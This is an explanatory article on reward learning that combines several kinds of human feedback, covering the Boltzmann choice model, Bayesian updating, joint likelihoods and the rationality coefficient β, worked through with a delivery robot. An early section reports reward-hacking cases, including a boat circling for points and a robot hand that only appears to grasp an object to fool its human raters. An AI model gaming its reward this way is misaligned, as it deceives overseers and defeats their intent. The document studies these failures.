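# Combining Demonstrations, Comparisons, Corrections and Ratings in One Reward Learner

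## Reward learning and the kinds of feedback it uses

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers its goal from human behaviour. It belongs to reinforcement learning, where an agent, such as a robot or a language model, learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. A programmer usually writes the rule that produces the score, but a reward learner estimates it from people who show it what to do, choose between two of its attempts, correct what it did, rate its attempts or stop it. Most methods use one kind of feedback at a time. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) found relatively little work on combining several kinds, most of it covering only demonstrations and comparisons.

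### The trouble with hand-written rewards

For some tasks, it is hard to write a reward function by hand. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write one. A simple rule that roughly fits the task often leads to behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

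*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects cases of this kind. In 2016, researchers trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. In a 2021 competition built on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels to kill monsters, because kills raised their score.

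Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, note that even experienced practitioners commonly arrive at their reward functions by trial and error. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 such practitioners to set eight weights in the reward for a simulated moon lander so that it matched an expert's preferences between pairs of video clips. Five participants saw only the total reward that their weights gave to each clip, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad 20% of the time. The other six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert, and their agents landed on the pad 63% of the time. The groups were tiny and the standard errors were close to 20 percentage points, so the size of the gap is uncertain. It is clearer that the task took a lot of work, since participants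 adjusted the weights about 50 times without the score and 44 times with it.

The quality of a learned reward is limited by the quality of the feedback people give, and people can misjudge what they see. In one robot task from the 2017 work on preferences, people watched a mechanical hand on a screen and judged its attempts to grasp an object. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth.

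### Basic vocabulary

Suppose a robot delivers parcels across a town and can take any of three routes. Its owner may care about speed or about keeping the robot away from people.

| Route | Reward A (speed) | Reward B (distance from people) |
|---|---|---|
| X, straight through the crowded square | 2 | 0 |
| Y, along the side streets | 1 | 1 |
| Z, the long way round the edge of town | 0 | 2 |

A *reward function* is a rule that scores states, actions or whole behaviours, and an agent trains to maximise those scores. A and B are two candidate reward functions. A *trajectory* is one stretch of behaviour, here a trip along one route, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards. The numbers in the table are returns. Many formulations also multiply later rewards by a discount factor below one, so they count for less. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, such as which way to turn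 at each corner. A *reward model* is a learned estimate of the reward function, usually a neural network.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) applies the same terms to language models. It treats the prompt as the state and the written answer as the action, so a trajectory is one answer and the reward function scores how well that answer serves the prompt.

The robot has a description of the three routes but not of its owner's reward function. If it plans with A when the owner's function is B, it will pick the worst route.

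### What each feedback type records

A *demonstration* is a trajectory that a person produces to show the desired behaviour, as when the owner steers the robot along route X. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, define it as independent of anything the agent has done, so the record contains only the person's trajectory. It directly shows what the person did when free to do anything, but not how much worse the alternatives would have been.

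In a *comparison*, a person sees two trajectories and chooses the better one. Christiano and colleagues used video clips of one to two seconds, and their contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. The contractors could also call two clips equally good or say that they could not compare them, and the pairs they could not compare were left out of the data. A comparison shows which trajectory is better, but not by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm using only this kind of data can systematically find the language model that people would like most, because the data do not show whether fixing a factual error on one prompt is worth more than improving the style on another.

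A *correction* is a person's change to a trajectory that the agent produced. The owner might push the robot off the square and into a side street. From the original and changed trajectories, the learner can infer that the change was an improvement, but not that the result is what the person would ideally want. The timing of the correction is also informative. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) studied 876 corrections from 120 people. Estimates learned from the before-and-after pairs were good for inferring the person's goal, while estimates learned from the robot's behaviour leading up to the intervention were good for forecasting corrections.

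A *rating* is a score that a person gives to one trajectory on its own. Metz and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 10. A rating shows where a trajectory falls on the person's scale, but not how large each step on that scale is. Baur and colleagues therefore let the thresholds between grades be unevenly spaced, since the gap between a 5 and a 6 need not equal the gap between a 9 and a 10.

Studies disagree about whether people find comparisons or ratings easier. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier than numerical scores in some domains. But *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by White, Wu and colleagues (2023), found that people spent less mental effort on ratings and had more success with them.

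A *stop signal* is the least detailed of the five. Someone halts the agent, and the record contains the trajectory so far and the time of the halt. The learner can infer that the behaviour had become unacceptable by then, but not what the agent should have done instead. A trip that nobody interrupts is also weak evidence, since it shows only that the person had not yet found the behaviour bad enough to stop.

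### The Boltzmann choice model

To learn from any of this, a program needs an assumption about how a person's reward leads to the feedback that the person gives. A common one is the Boltzmann rule, a model of human decisions from psychology and economics that reward learners had already applied to demonstrations and comparisons by 2017. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many other feedback types, though not all, can also be read as a choice from a set of options, so that the same rule covers them. The probability of choosing option c, if r is the true reward function, is proportional to exp(β × return):

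P(c | r) = exp(β · R(c)) / Σ exp(β · R(c′))

Here R(c) is the return, under r, of the trajectory that option c stands for. The sum runs over every option c′ in the *choice set*, the options we assume the person chose from.

The *rationality coefficient* β expresses how strongly a person's choices follow the reward. At β = 0 the person picks at random. As β grows, they pick the better option more often, and at infinity they always do. Jeon and colleagues justified the Boltzmann rule by maximum entropy: if all we know about a person is the average amount by which their choices fall short of the best available return, the rule is the distribution that adds the fewest further assumptions. A larger shortfall means a smaller β.

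With two options the rule becomes the *Bradley-Terry model*, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(first preferred to second | r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (R(first) − R(second))))

Only the difference between the returns matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other.

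An owner who cares about speed and has β = 1 must choose between routes X and Y, which are worth 2 and 1 under reward A. The owner picks X with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. At β = 5, the probability is 0.99. People sometimes make mistakes even when one option is much better, so Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the answer is random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

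In a comparison, the choice set is known because the person saw both options. For the other feedback types, the designer has to assume one. A demonstrator implicitly chooses among all the trajectories they could have produced. In a correction, the options are all the changes the person could have made or, in a simpler version, only the original and improved trajectories. Someone who stops a robot chooses between letting it carry on and having it stand still for the rest of the time. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about an implicit choice set can lead to a wrong inference about the reward.

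Ratings need a different formula. Baur and colleagues assume that the person perceives the return with some noise and reports the grade whose thresholds the perceived return falls between. They also model stops in more detail, so that the chance of intervention rises as the agent's mistakes add up. The Boltzmann rule is still used, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and corrections together.

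### Bayes' rule

The choice model runs from reward to feedback, and a learner has to go in the opposite direction. Bayes' rule does this:

P(r | D) = P(D | r) · P(r) / Σ P(D | r′) · P(r′)

D is the feedback received. P(r) is the *prior*, the learner's belief in reward function r before the feedback. P(D | r) is the *likelihood*, the probability of that feedback if r were the true reward function. The choice model gives this probability. P(r | D) is the *posterior*, the learner's belief in r after the feedback. The sum in the denominator runs over all the reward functions under consideration and makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

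Suppose the delivery robot has a prior of 0.5 on each of A and B, and its owner says they prefer X to Y. At β = 1, the likelihood of that answer is 0.73 under A and 0.27 under B, so the robot's belief in A rises to 0.73. If the owner had instead demonstrated route X, with all three routes in the choice set, the likelihoods would have been 0.67 under A and 0.09 under B, and the belief in A would have risen to 0.88. The demonstration is stronger evidence here because the owner also chose X over Z, the best route under B.

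The sums are easy to do by hand with two reward functions and three routes. But a neural network can represent far too many reward functions to sum over, and there are usually too many possible trajectories as well. Researchers therefore approximate the posterior or find the single reward function that makes the observed feedback most probable. The second option takes less computation, but it doesn't show how many other reward functions fit the feedback almost as well.

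### Where feedback types already meet

Robots that learn household and factory work often get demonstrations first and corrections later. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) started from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then let the robots attempt laundry folding, box assembly and espresso making while experts occasionally took over to fix mistakes. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the rate of work and roughly halved the failures. However, the corrections trained the policy directly, and the reward came from labels of each attempt's outcome, so the system combined feedback types without inferring a reward from all of them. *BEE* (2026) uses corrections more carefully. It builds on the observation that people correct a robot consistently along some dimensions of a movement and variably along others, and it keeps the policy close to the human only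 where the corrections agree.

Language models went through a similar sequence. To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of today's chatbots, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The model learned first from demonstrations, which were answers people had written to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked the model's own outputs on 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on those rankings. Labellers preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Liu and colleagues point out that one reason for adding rankings is that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

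The order is still the same, with one stage added. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the current sequence as written examples, then preferences between pairs of answers, then rewards from a program that checks the outcome, such as whether code passes its tests. Many of the preferences no longer come from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the open model OLMo 3 was trained on 125,000 pairs labelled by a rule of thumb and another 125,000 judged by a GPT model. In the standard sequence, the written examples train the policy by imitation but are not used to train the reward model. They could be, if each example were treated as preferred to the policy's own attempt.

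Suppose the owner of the delivery robot demonstrates route X on Monday, then on Tuesday pushes the robot off the square and onto route Z. The demonstration is evidence for reward A, and the correction is evidence for reward B. A learner that keeps a single belief has to combine the two and decide how much each should count. In the Boltzmann model, this depends on the β it assigns to each type of feedback. The disagreement could be noise, or a sign that the learner has the wrong model of how this owner demonstrates or corrects. Jeon and colleagues caution that with a wrong model of the human, a robot may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. The robot could also ask the owner for more feedback, either by requesting another demonstration or by offering two routes to compare, and it would have to choose between them.

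## The joint likelihood: how mixed feedback updates one belief about the reward

The owner gave the robot conflicting evidence by demonstrating route X on Monday and pushing it onto route Z on Tuesday. In 2020, Jeon and colleagues proposed a way to interpret both as choices that fit the Boltzmann rule, which they call *reward-rational choices*. For each candidate reward function, the learner calculates how probable each choice would be, then multiplies the probabilities.

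### Choice sets and grounding functions

Reward functions score trajectories, but a lot of feedback, such as a push or a press of the off switch, isn't a trajectory and so has no return. Jeon and colleagues therefore use a *grounding function*, written ψ, which maps each option in the choice set to the trajectory or trajectories it stands for. For example, the instruction "stay out of the square" fits every route that avoids the square, so the learner averages the returns of those routes.

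In comparisons and demonstrations, every option is already a trajectory, so it grounds to itself.

For a correction, the grounding function turns a push into a full trajectory. It moves the robot's planned path at the point of contact and bends the rest smoothly to fit. For example, a push at the edge of the square might change route X into route Y.

Pressing the off switch grounds to the robot's path up to that point and then standing still, and not pressing it grounds to the route the robot had planned.

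The table applies these rules to the delivery robot with β = 1, on the assumption that a robot halted at the edge of the square earns 0 under both reward functions.

| Feedback | Choice set | Probability under A | Probability under B | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison: Z over Y | Y, Z | 0.27 | 0.73 | × 0.37 |
| Demonstration of X | X, Y, Z | 0.67 | 0.09 | × 7.4 |
| Correction from X to Y, any push possible | X, Y, Z | 0.24 | 0.24 | × 1 |
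| Correction from X to Y, two options | X, Y | 0.27 | 0.73 | × 0.37 |
| Off switch on route X | stand still, X | 0.12 | 0.50 | × 0.24 |

The two rows for corrections describe the same push. If the owner could have sent the robot down any route, a push onto the middle one is equally likely under A and B, and the robot learns nothing. If the only alternative was to leave the robot on X, the push is evidence for B.

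Ratings don't fit this scheme well. Metz and colleagues describe a rating as a choice of score for a fixed trajectory, so every score grounds to the same trajectory. The Boltzmann rule would then make all scores equally likely, whatever the reward.

### Multiplying the evidence

For n pieces of feedback c₁ to cₙ, the joint likelihood is a product with one factor for each piece:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = Π exp(βᵢ · R(ψᵢ(cᵢ))) / Σ exp(βᵢ · R(ψᵢ(c)))

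Each factor is the Boltzmann rule for one piece of feedback. It has its own β, since a person may compare two routes more reliably than they can steer a robot along one. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(r | c₁, …, cₙ) ∝ P(r) · P(c₁, …, cₙ | r)

Odds are the easiest way to track belief when there are two candidate reward functions. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and every β is 1. A demonstration of X multiplies the odds of A over B by e², or about 7.4, because X is worth two points more under A than under B. The owner then chooses Z over Y in a comparison, which multiplies the odds by 1/e. The odds are now e to 1, so the robot's belief in A is about 73%. The order of the feedback makes no difference. A second comparison with the same answer would bring the odds back to even.

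The owner's push from X to Z on Tuesday divides the odds by e², whichever of the two choice sets the robot assumes. This cancels Monday's demonstration and returns the belief to 50%.

As β approaches infinity, each factor becomes a hard constraint. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* uses this limit for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops. Its learner discards any reward function that scores the chosen trajectory below an alternative. With hard constraints, demonstrating X would eliminate B and choosing Z over Y would eliminate A, leaving the robot with no candidates. A finite β allows for the possibility that one of the choices was a mistake.

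Researchers still multiply the likelihoods of different feedback types. Baur and colleagues do this for demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, and point out that a learner can add any feedback type that has a likelihood, even if it doesn't follow the Boltzmann rule.

### The robot-arm case study

Jeon and colleagues illustrated the combination with a robot arm that plans movements near a person and a table. Its reward function has three weights, for efficiency, distance from the person and distance from the table. The learner starts with 1,371 candidate settings of these weights and narrows them down with hard constraints.

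First, a designer writes a reward function by hand, with equal weights, that produces good movements in two training environments. The learner treats these weights as a choice among all the reward functions the designer could have written, rather than taking them literally. It maps each function to the movements it would produce in training, so any weights that produce the same movements there remain feasible. This leaves a fairly large set of weights, which produce very different movements in two test environments, some of them too close to the person.

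The robot then shows an inefficient movement that stays too close to the table, and the person replaces it with a more efficient one. This removes settings that give up a lot of efficiency to stay near the table. Finally, the person compares two movements and picks the one that puts efficiency ahead of distance from the table. Every setting that remains gives the right behaviour in all four environments.

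In this worked example, the feedback follows from true weights that the researchers chose, so none of the answers is wrong. With hard constraints, a single wrong answer could have permanently ruled out the true weights.

### Premises of the product

The argument for multiplying the likelihoods has four premises:

1. One reward function lies behind all the feedback.
2. The observations are independent given that reward function. If the learner already knew the reward, one piece of feedback would not help it predict another.
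3. The learner knows the choice set for each piece of feedback.
4. The choice model gives the right probability for each choice.

Assuming a single reward function lets every factor use the same r, and assuming independence lets the learner multiply the factors. The choice sets and the choice model determine the value of each factor. All four premises can fail with real people, and a wrong model of the person can make different types of feedback appear to contradict each other.

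### Rewards that change or differ

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six scenarios came up repeatedly in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same scenario changed about 6–20% of the time on average. Part of this fits the Boltzmann rule, because people changed their answers more often when their own priorities made the two patients nearly equal. But when the researchers fitted a separate decision model to each session, a person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Random errors around a fixed reward function would not produce that drift.

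Suppose the robot's owner demonstrates X in spring, comes to care more about distance from people, and chooses Z over Y in autumn. The product still gives 73% for A, because it can't discount the older evidence. It's also unclear whether it should always discount that evidence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions (2024)* raises the question of which of a person's changing preferences a system ought to optimise. Keswani and colleagues argue that the answer depends on whether the change reflects new values or something arbitrary, such as fatigue.

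The premise also fails when feedback comes from people who want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning (2023)* proved that fitting one reward function to their comparisons ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives (2026)* adds that this result holds in the limit of unlimited comparisons, with a reward model flexible enough to fit them. The learned reward then resembles an election result more than an estimate of what any one person wants.

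### Options the person never considered

Suppose the owner cares about distance from people but doesn't know about the road round the edge of town, so they choose between X and Y, and demonstrate Y. A robot that knew these were the only two options the owner considered would raise its belief in B to 73%. If it assumed that all three routes were options, it would stay at 50%. If it thought that the square was closed and the owner was choosing between Y and Z, it would wrongly raise its belief in A to 73%.

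Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, found that mistakes of this last kind do the most damage. In their simulations, a person gave the best demonstration from one choice set while the robot assumed another. The robot did worst when each set had options the other lacked and only the robot's set included the best demonstration. It then earned an average of 2.06 points less true reward than a robot that knew the person's real choice set. The average loss in the other four kinds of mismatch was at most 0.23. The median loss was zero in all five, so a few very large losses account for the high average.

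Freedman and colleagues suggest that assuming too large a choice set may be safer than assuming one that is too small. In the example of the unknown road, this would leave the robot undecided instead of wrong. The problem applies to language models too. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback (2026)* lists complete information about the available choices as a limiting assumption of its model for learning from demonstrations.

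### How people really choose

The Boltzmann rule treats every option as separate, even when some are almost the same. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested this with paths around an obstacle. In one group, people chose between one path on the left and one on the right, and 47.5% went left. A second group had two extra paths on the right, both very similar to the original right-hand path. The Boltzmann rule predicted that only 23% of this group would go left, but 41% did. The second group had only 37 people, but the difference between 23% and 41% was statistically significant. The paper's alternative, which gives less weight to each path in a cluster of similar ones, predicted 47.5%, which was not significantly different from the result.

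Near-duplicates also distort what a learner infers. If the delivery robot's map lists two almost identical lanes across the square, a demonstration of Z multiplies the odds of B over A by 11.3 instead of 7.4, even though the owner has done the same thing.

More recent work has questioned what quantity people compare when they choose between two clips. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a vehicle that loses a point for each move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. The vehicle collects more points in the first clip, but in the second it makes the best possible moves towards the goal. The usual formula favours the first clip, but a rival formula favours the second because it scores each clip by how far it falls short of the best possible play. Knox and colleagues found in 2022 that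 the rival formula fits people's answers better.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed that training could make people's answers fit either formula more closely, and that rewording the question did so in some settings. The right likelihood for a comparison therefore depends partly on how the interface words the question. The two formulas agree on complete trips from the same starting point, such as the three delivery routes, so the choice between them matters mainly for short clips.

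### Feedback that depends on other feedback

In Li, Canberk and colleagues' *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021), two robot arms carry a bag of groceries towards the wrong part of a table. A person can push only one arm at a time, so the first push moves that arm the right way but also squeezes or stretches the bag. A second push, on the other arm, restores the bag's shape. A learner that treats the pushes as independent infers from the first one that the person doesn't mind damaging the bag.

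Nine participants each gave corrections in five episodes, and the learner had to identify the right reward function out of three. When it treated the pushes as independent and multiplied their likelihoods, it succeeded 31% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Using only the final trajectory raised accuracy to 53%. The paper's method reached 82% by replacing the product with a single likelihood for the whole sequence, which accounts for the intermediate trajectories and the effort of each push. Results varied a lot between participants.

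Words and actions can depend on each other in the same way. In *QuickLAP*, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied drivers who nudge the steering wheel and say something like "stay away from the cones". Their learner multiplies the probability of the nudge by the probability of the words *given* the nudge. The rules of probability allow this without assuming that the two are independent. A language model interprets the words in the context of the nudge, so even a vague "stay away" can be useful. In simulated driving and robot manipulation, the method cut the error in the learned reward by over 70% compared with using corrections alone or combining them with language by simpler rules.

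### Meta-choice

If a designer asks for demonstrations first and comparisons later, the type of feedback reveals nothing about the reward. But a person who can choose how to respond also reveals something by that choice. Jeon and colleagues call it the *meta-choice* and add a factor for it:

P(c | r) = P(c | r, type) · P(type | r)

The new factor also follows the Boltzmann rule, with its own coefficient β₀. The value of a feedback type is the average return the person can expect from using it.

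Suppose the robot sets off along route X and the owner presses the off switch. If the off switch is the only control, the belief in B rises from 50% to 81%, using the figures in the table. If the owner could also have redirected the robot to any route, the same press raises the belief in B only to 57%, with every β still at 1, including β₀. The increase is smaller because someone who cared about distance from people would usually have redirected the robot, since sending it along Z is worth much more to them than stopping it.

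Jeon and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world where an agent had to reach a goal and avoid lava. A simulated person could correct the agent or turn it off. In one layout, every correction led through lava, so turning the agent off was best. In the other, a correction was best. One learner used only the content of the feedback, while a second also used the person's choice of feedback type. The second learner ruled out more reward functions. It also had lower regret in new environments, and its advantage grew with β₀. At β₀ = 0, when the person picked a type at random, the two performed equally well.

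Under meta-choice, the learner can still treat its observations as independent given the reward and multiply their likelihoods, but each likelihood must include the probability that the person would choose that type of feedback, which depends on the other types available. For example, adding a redirect button to the delivery robot changes what the learner should infer when the owner presses the off switch, even if the owner never uses the new button.

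The extra factor can also mislead the learner. When simulated people chose a feedback type at random but the learner assumed they had chosen carefully, its beliefs were far from correct and its regret was high. When they chose with moderate care, a wrong β₀ had little effect on its beliefs. Jeon and colleagues therefore suggest ignoring the meta-choice for people who are poor at picking the best type.

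All of these people were simulated, but a 2026 study by Wang and Fitzgerald provides related evidence from real users. Its learner combined the behaviour before each intervention with the correction itself, and it inferred goals and predicted corrections well, even for participants who were not in its training data. The decision to step in was therefore informative in itself, but the study covered only corrections, so it did not test how people choose between feedback types.

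## The rationality coefficient: how much weight each feedback type gets

When the delivery robot's owner demonstrated route X and then chose Z over Y, the robot ended up 73% sure of reward A, with every β set to 1. If each feedback type has its own β, the demonstration adds twice its β to the logarithm of the odds, and the comparison subtracts its own β once:

log-odds of A over B = 2 · β(demonstration) − β(comparison)

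The coefficients therefore act as weights. The robot favours A if the comparison's β is less than twice the demonstration's, and B if it is more.

| β for demonstrations | β for comparisons | Log-odds of A over B | Belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 99.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | −1 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 3 | −2.8 | 6% |

The owner gives the same demonstration and the same comparison in every row. In the last row, the robot treats the demonstration as almost random and expects the comparison to be right 95% of the time, so its belief in A falls to 6%.

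The sum is this simple because A and B give the routes the same three values in a different order. In general, the log-likelihood of a choice c is

β · R(c) − log Σ exp(β · R(c′))

The second term also depends on the candidate reward function, so doubling β does not exactly double the evidence.

Despite its influence, β often gets little attention. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier studies typically either left out β, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one value for every feedback type. The standard comparison formula for language models, as Liu and colleagues give it, also has no β.

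### Why β should differ between feedback types

To demonstrate a task with a robot arm, a person has to control several joints at once, and the arm may wobble or overshoot in ways the person doesn't intend. Picking the better of two video clips only requires watching them. The same person is therefore likely to have a lower β for demonstrations than for comparisons. The gap depends on the task and the controls, so a value that suits one robot may not suit another.

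Some mistakes affect only one feedback type. Ghosal and colleagues give the example of someone with wrong beliefs about how the environment responds to actions. This person will plan badly and give poor demonstrations, but can still compare two finished trajectories.

β can even vary within a feedback type. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses two sets of demonstrations. People give the first set without guidance and may overlook some features of the task. They give the second after the robot has directed their attention to features that the first set left unclear. The learner assumes one reward function for both sets but gives each set its own rationality coefficients.

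### What happens when β is wrong

Ghosal and colleagues derived three results about the β a learner assumes. One is that if the person never makes a mistake, the true reward function is a best fit to the feedback at any finite β. For example, an error-free owner who cares about speed always demonstrates X. Raising β from 1 to 5 changes the probability of that demonstration from 0.67 to 0.99 under A, and from 0.09 to 0.00005 under B, but A fits the demonstration better at both values.

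However, the proof leaves out the sum in the denominator of the Boltzmann rule, so the result holds for A against B but not for every set of candidates. A reward function that gave X, Y and Z the values 3, 0 and 1 would fit the demonstration better than the true reward function, A, even though it wrongly ranks the long way round above the side streets. At β = 1, it would make the demonstration 84% probable, compared with 67% under A.

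A higher β also makes the learner more confident. At β = 0 the posterior equals the prior, and as β approaches infinity each choice becomes a hard constraint. After one demonstration of X, the robot's belief in A is 50% at β = 0, 88% at β = 1 and 99.995% at β = 5.

The proof covers only the two ends of the range, and confidence doesn't always rise steadily between them. Suppose two candidate reward functions both favour the option the person chose, one by two points and the other by one. As β rises from zero, belief in the two-point candidate climbs from 50% to a peak of 55% near β = 0.9, then drops back towards 50%, because at high β both candidates make the choice almost certain.

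The remaining result concerns mistakes. If a choice falls short of the best option by a gap Δ under the true reward function, then

P(choice | true reward) ≤ exp(−β · Δ)

Deleting every term in the Boltzmann rule's denominator except the one for the best option can only make the fraction larger, and it leaves exp(−β · Δ). The likelihood of the true reward function therefore shrinks exponentially as β rises. If an owner who cares about speed picks Z over X by mistake, the likelihood of that answer under A is 0.12 at β = 1, 0.0025 at β = 3 and 0.00005 at β = 5.

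This is why it is usually safer to underestimate β than to overestimate it. Suppose an owner cares about speed but answers so carelessly that their true β is 0.1, so they pick X over Z only 55% of the time. After a wrong answer, a robot that assumes β = 1 assigns 88% probability to the wrong reward function, while a robot that assumes β = 0.1 assigns it only 55%. If the owner is more careful and their true β is 1, a robot that assumes 0.1 will need more answers than necessary, but it won't become confident after a single mistake.

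Ghosal and colleagues saw the same asymmetry in simulations. Overestimating β raised regret, while underestimating it had little effect on regret but made the learned reward values less accurate.

The advice to guess β low works best when the robot learns from one feedback type. When it combines a demonstration with a comparison that contradicts it, the ratio of their β values determines which has more influence on the learned reward. Underestimating β for comparisons can then lead to the same wrong conclusion as overestimating it for demonstrations.

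Baur and colleagues tested how overestimating β affects a learner that combines several types of feedback. In two simulated grid worlds, the learner received 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration. In some runs, the simulated person answered the comparisons almost at random, with a β of 0.01, while the learner assumed 5. The agent kept at least 90% of its performance. In other runs, the demonstration had a β of 0.1 while the learner assumed 10, and the agent kept only 38% of its performance in one world and 50% in the other. Each setting had ten runs, with standard errors of up to 17 percentage points.

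One demonstration therefore did more damage than 64 comparisons. A likely reason is that a demonstration's likelihood has a factor for every step, and the learner applied its inflated β to each one.

### Calibrating β on known rewards

Ghosal and colleagues estimate β by telling a person which reward function to follow when giving feedback. Because this *calibration reward* is known, β is the only unknown in the Boltzmann rule, and they choose the value that makes the person's feedback most probable.

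For example, the robot's owner could pretend to care only about speed and answer 20 comparisons between X and Y. If they pick X 15 times, the best estimate of β solves 1 / (1 + exp(−β)) = 0.75, which gives β of about 1.1. If they pick X every time, the best estimate is infinite, so the learner needs a cap or a prior on β.

The researchers tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid with squares of four colours. Each reward function gave a value to every colour, and the learner considered 1,000 candidates. A simulated person gave five pieces of feedback under each of four calibration rewards, then five more under the reward function that the learner had to infer. The researchers repeated this for demonstrations, comparisons and stops. On average, the estimated β was within about 0.06 of the true value for all three. When the person's choices were very noisy, the fitted β led to much lower regret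 than the default of 1, and about the same regret as the true β.

The method requires people to adopt a reward function on request and to be as reliable with it as they are with their own. Seven volunteers followed assigned rewards in the grid world, but Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of calibration may be difficult elsewhere.

### People who make systematic mistakes

The Boltzmann rule describes random errors, but people also err in consistent directions. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three such biases:

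- A *myopic* person gives too little weight to later rewards.
- An *extremal* person judges an experience by its most intense moments and neglects the rest.
- An *optimistic* person overestimates the chance of good outcomes. The same formula with the sign reversed describes a pessimist.

The simulated people followed the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 but applied it to distorted values, so no single β describes any one of them exactly.

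Fitting β to demonstrations still lowered regret for myopic and extremal people. On a scale where 0 matches the best possible behaviour and 1 matches random behaviour, regret for a person with both biases was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the difference between the fitted β and the exact model could be due to chance.

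Fitting β helped because the default value overestimated how closely the person's behaviour followed the reward. In a further test with myopic demonstrators, lowering the default β to 0.5 brought regret closer to the level obtained with the fitted β, while raising it to 5 increased regret. Fitting β helped substantially with myopic comparisons but made little difference with myopic stops.

For optimistic people, fitting β did not help, and regret grew with the strength of the bias. The best value of β varied from one reward function to another, so a value learned from calibration rewards did not transfer well. Under strong optimism or pessimism, all of the candidate reward functions fit the demonstrations about equally badly. β describes only how random a person's choices are, so it can't represent someone who steers along the edge of a hazard because they are sure they won't slip.

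A learner can also infer rewards poorly even when the Boltzmann rule fits behaviour well. For extremely myopic people, the fitted β was stable across reward functions, and the rule could match their behaviour closely. The learner still did worse than one with an exact model of the bias, because almost every candidate reward function explained the behaviour equally well.

### β and the scale of the reward

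In the Boltzmann rule, β always multiplies a return, so a single feedback type can't separate the two. An owner who picks X over Y 73% of the time might have β = 1 and value the difference at one point, or have β = 0.5 and value it at two. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same problem in competitive games, where multiplying the players' rewards and their noise by the same number leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. Language-model training leaves β out, so the scale of the reward model also reflects the labellers' noise.

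This ambiguity does little harm to a learner with one feedback type and plenty of data, since doubling every reward does not change which policy is best. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, report that a learner with unlimited demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational person will rank all policies correctly even if its β is badly wrong. By contrast, even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can lead to a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. If β is known and correct, the demonstrations also determine the reward's scale, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the remaining ambiguity in the reward does not affect the ranking of policies.

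A wrong β was harmful in Ghosal and colleagues' study because their learner was more constrained. It had only five pieces of feedback, and all its candidate reward functions had the same overall size, so it could not compensate for an overestimated β by shrinking the reward.

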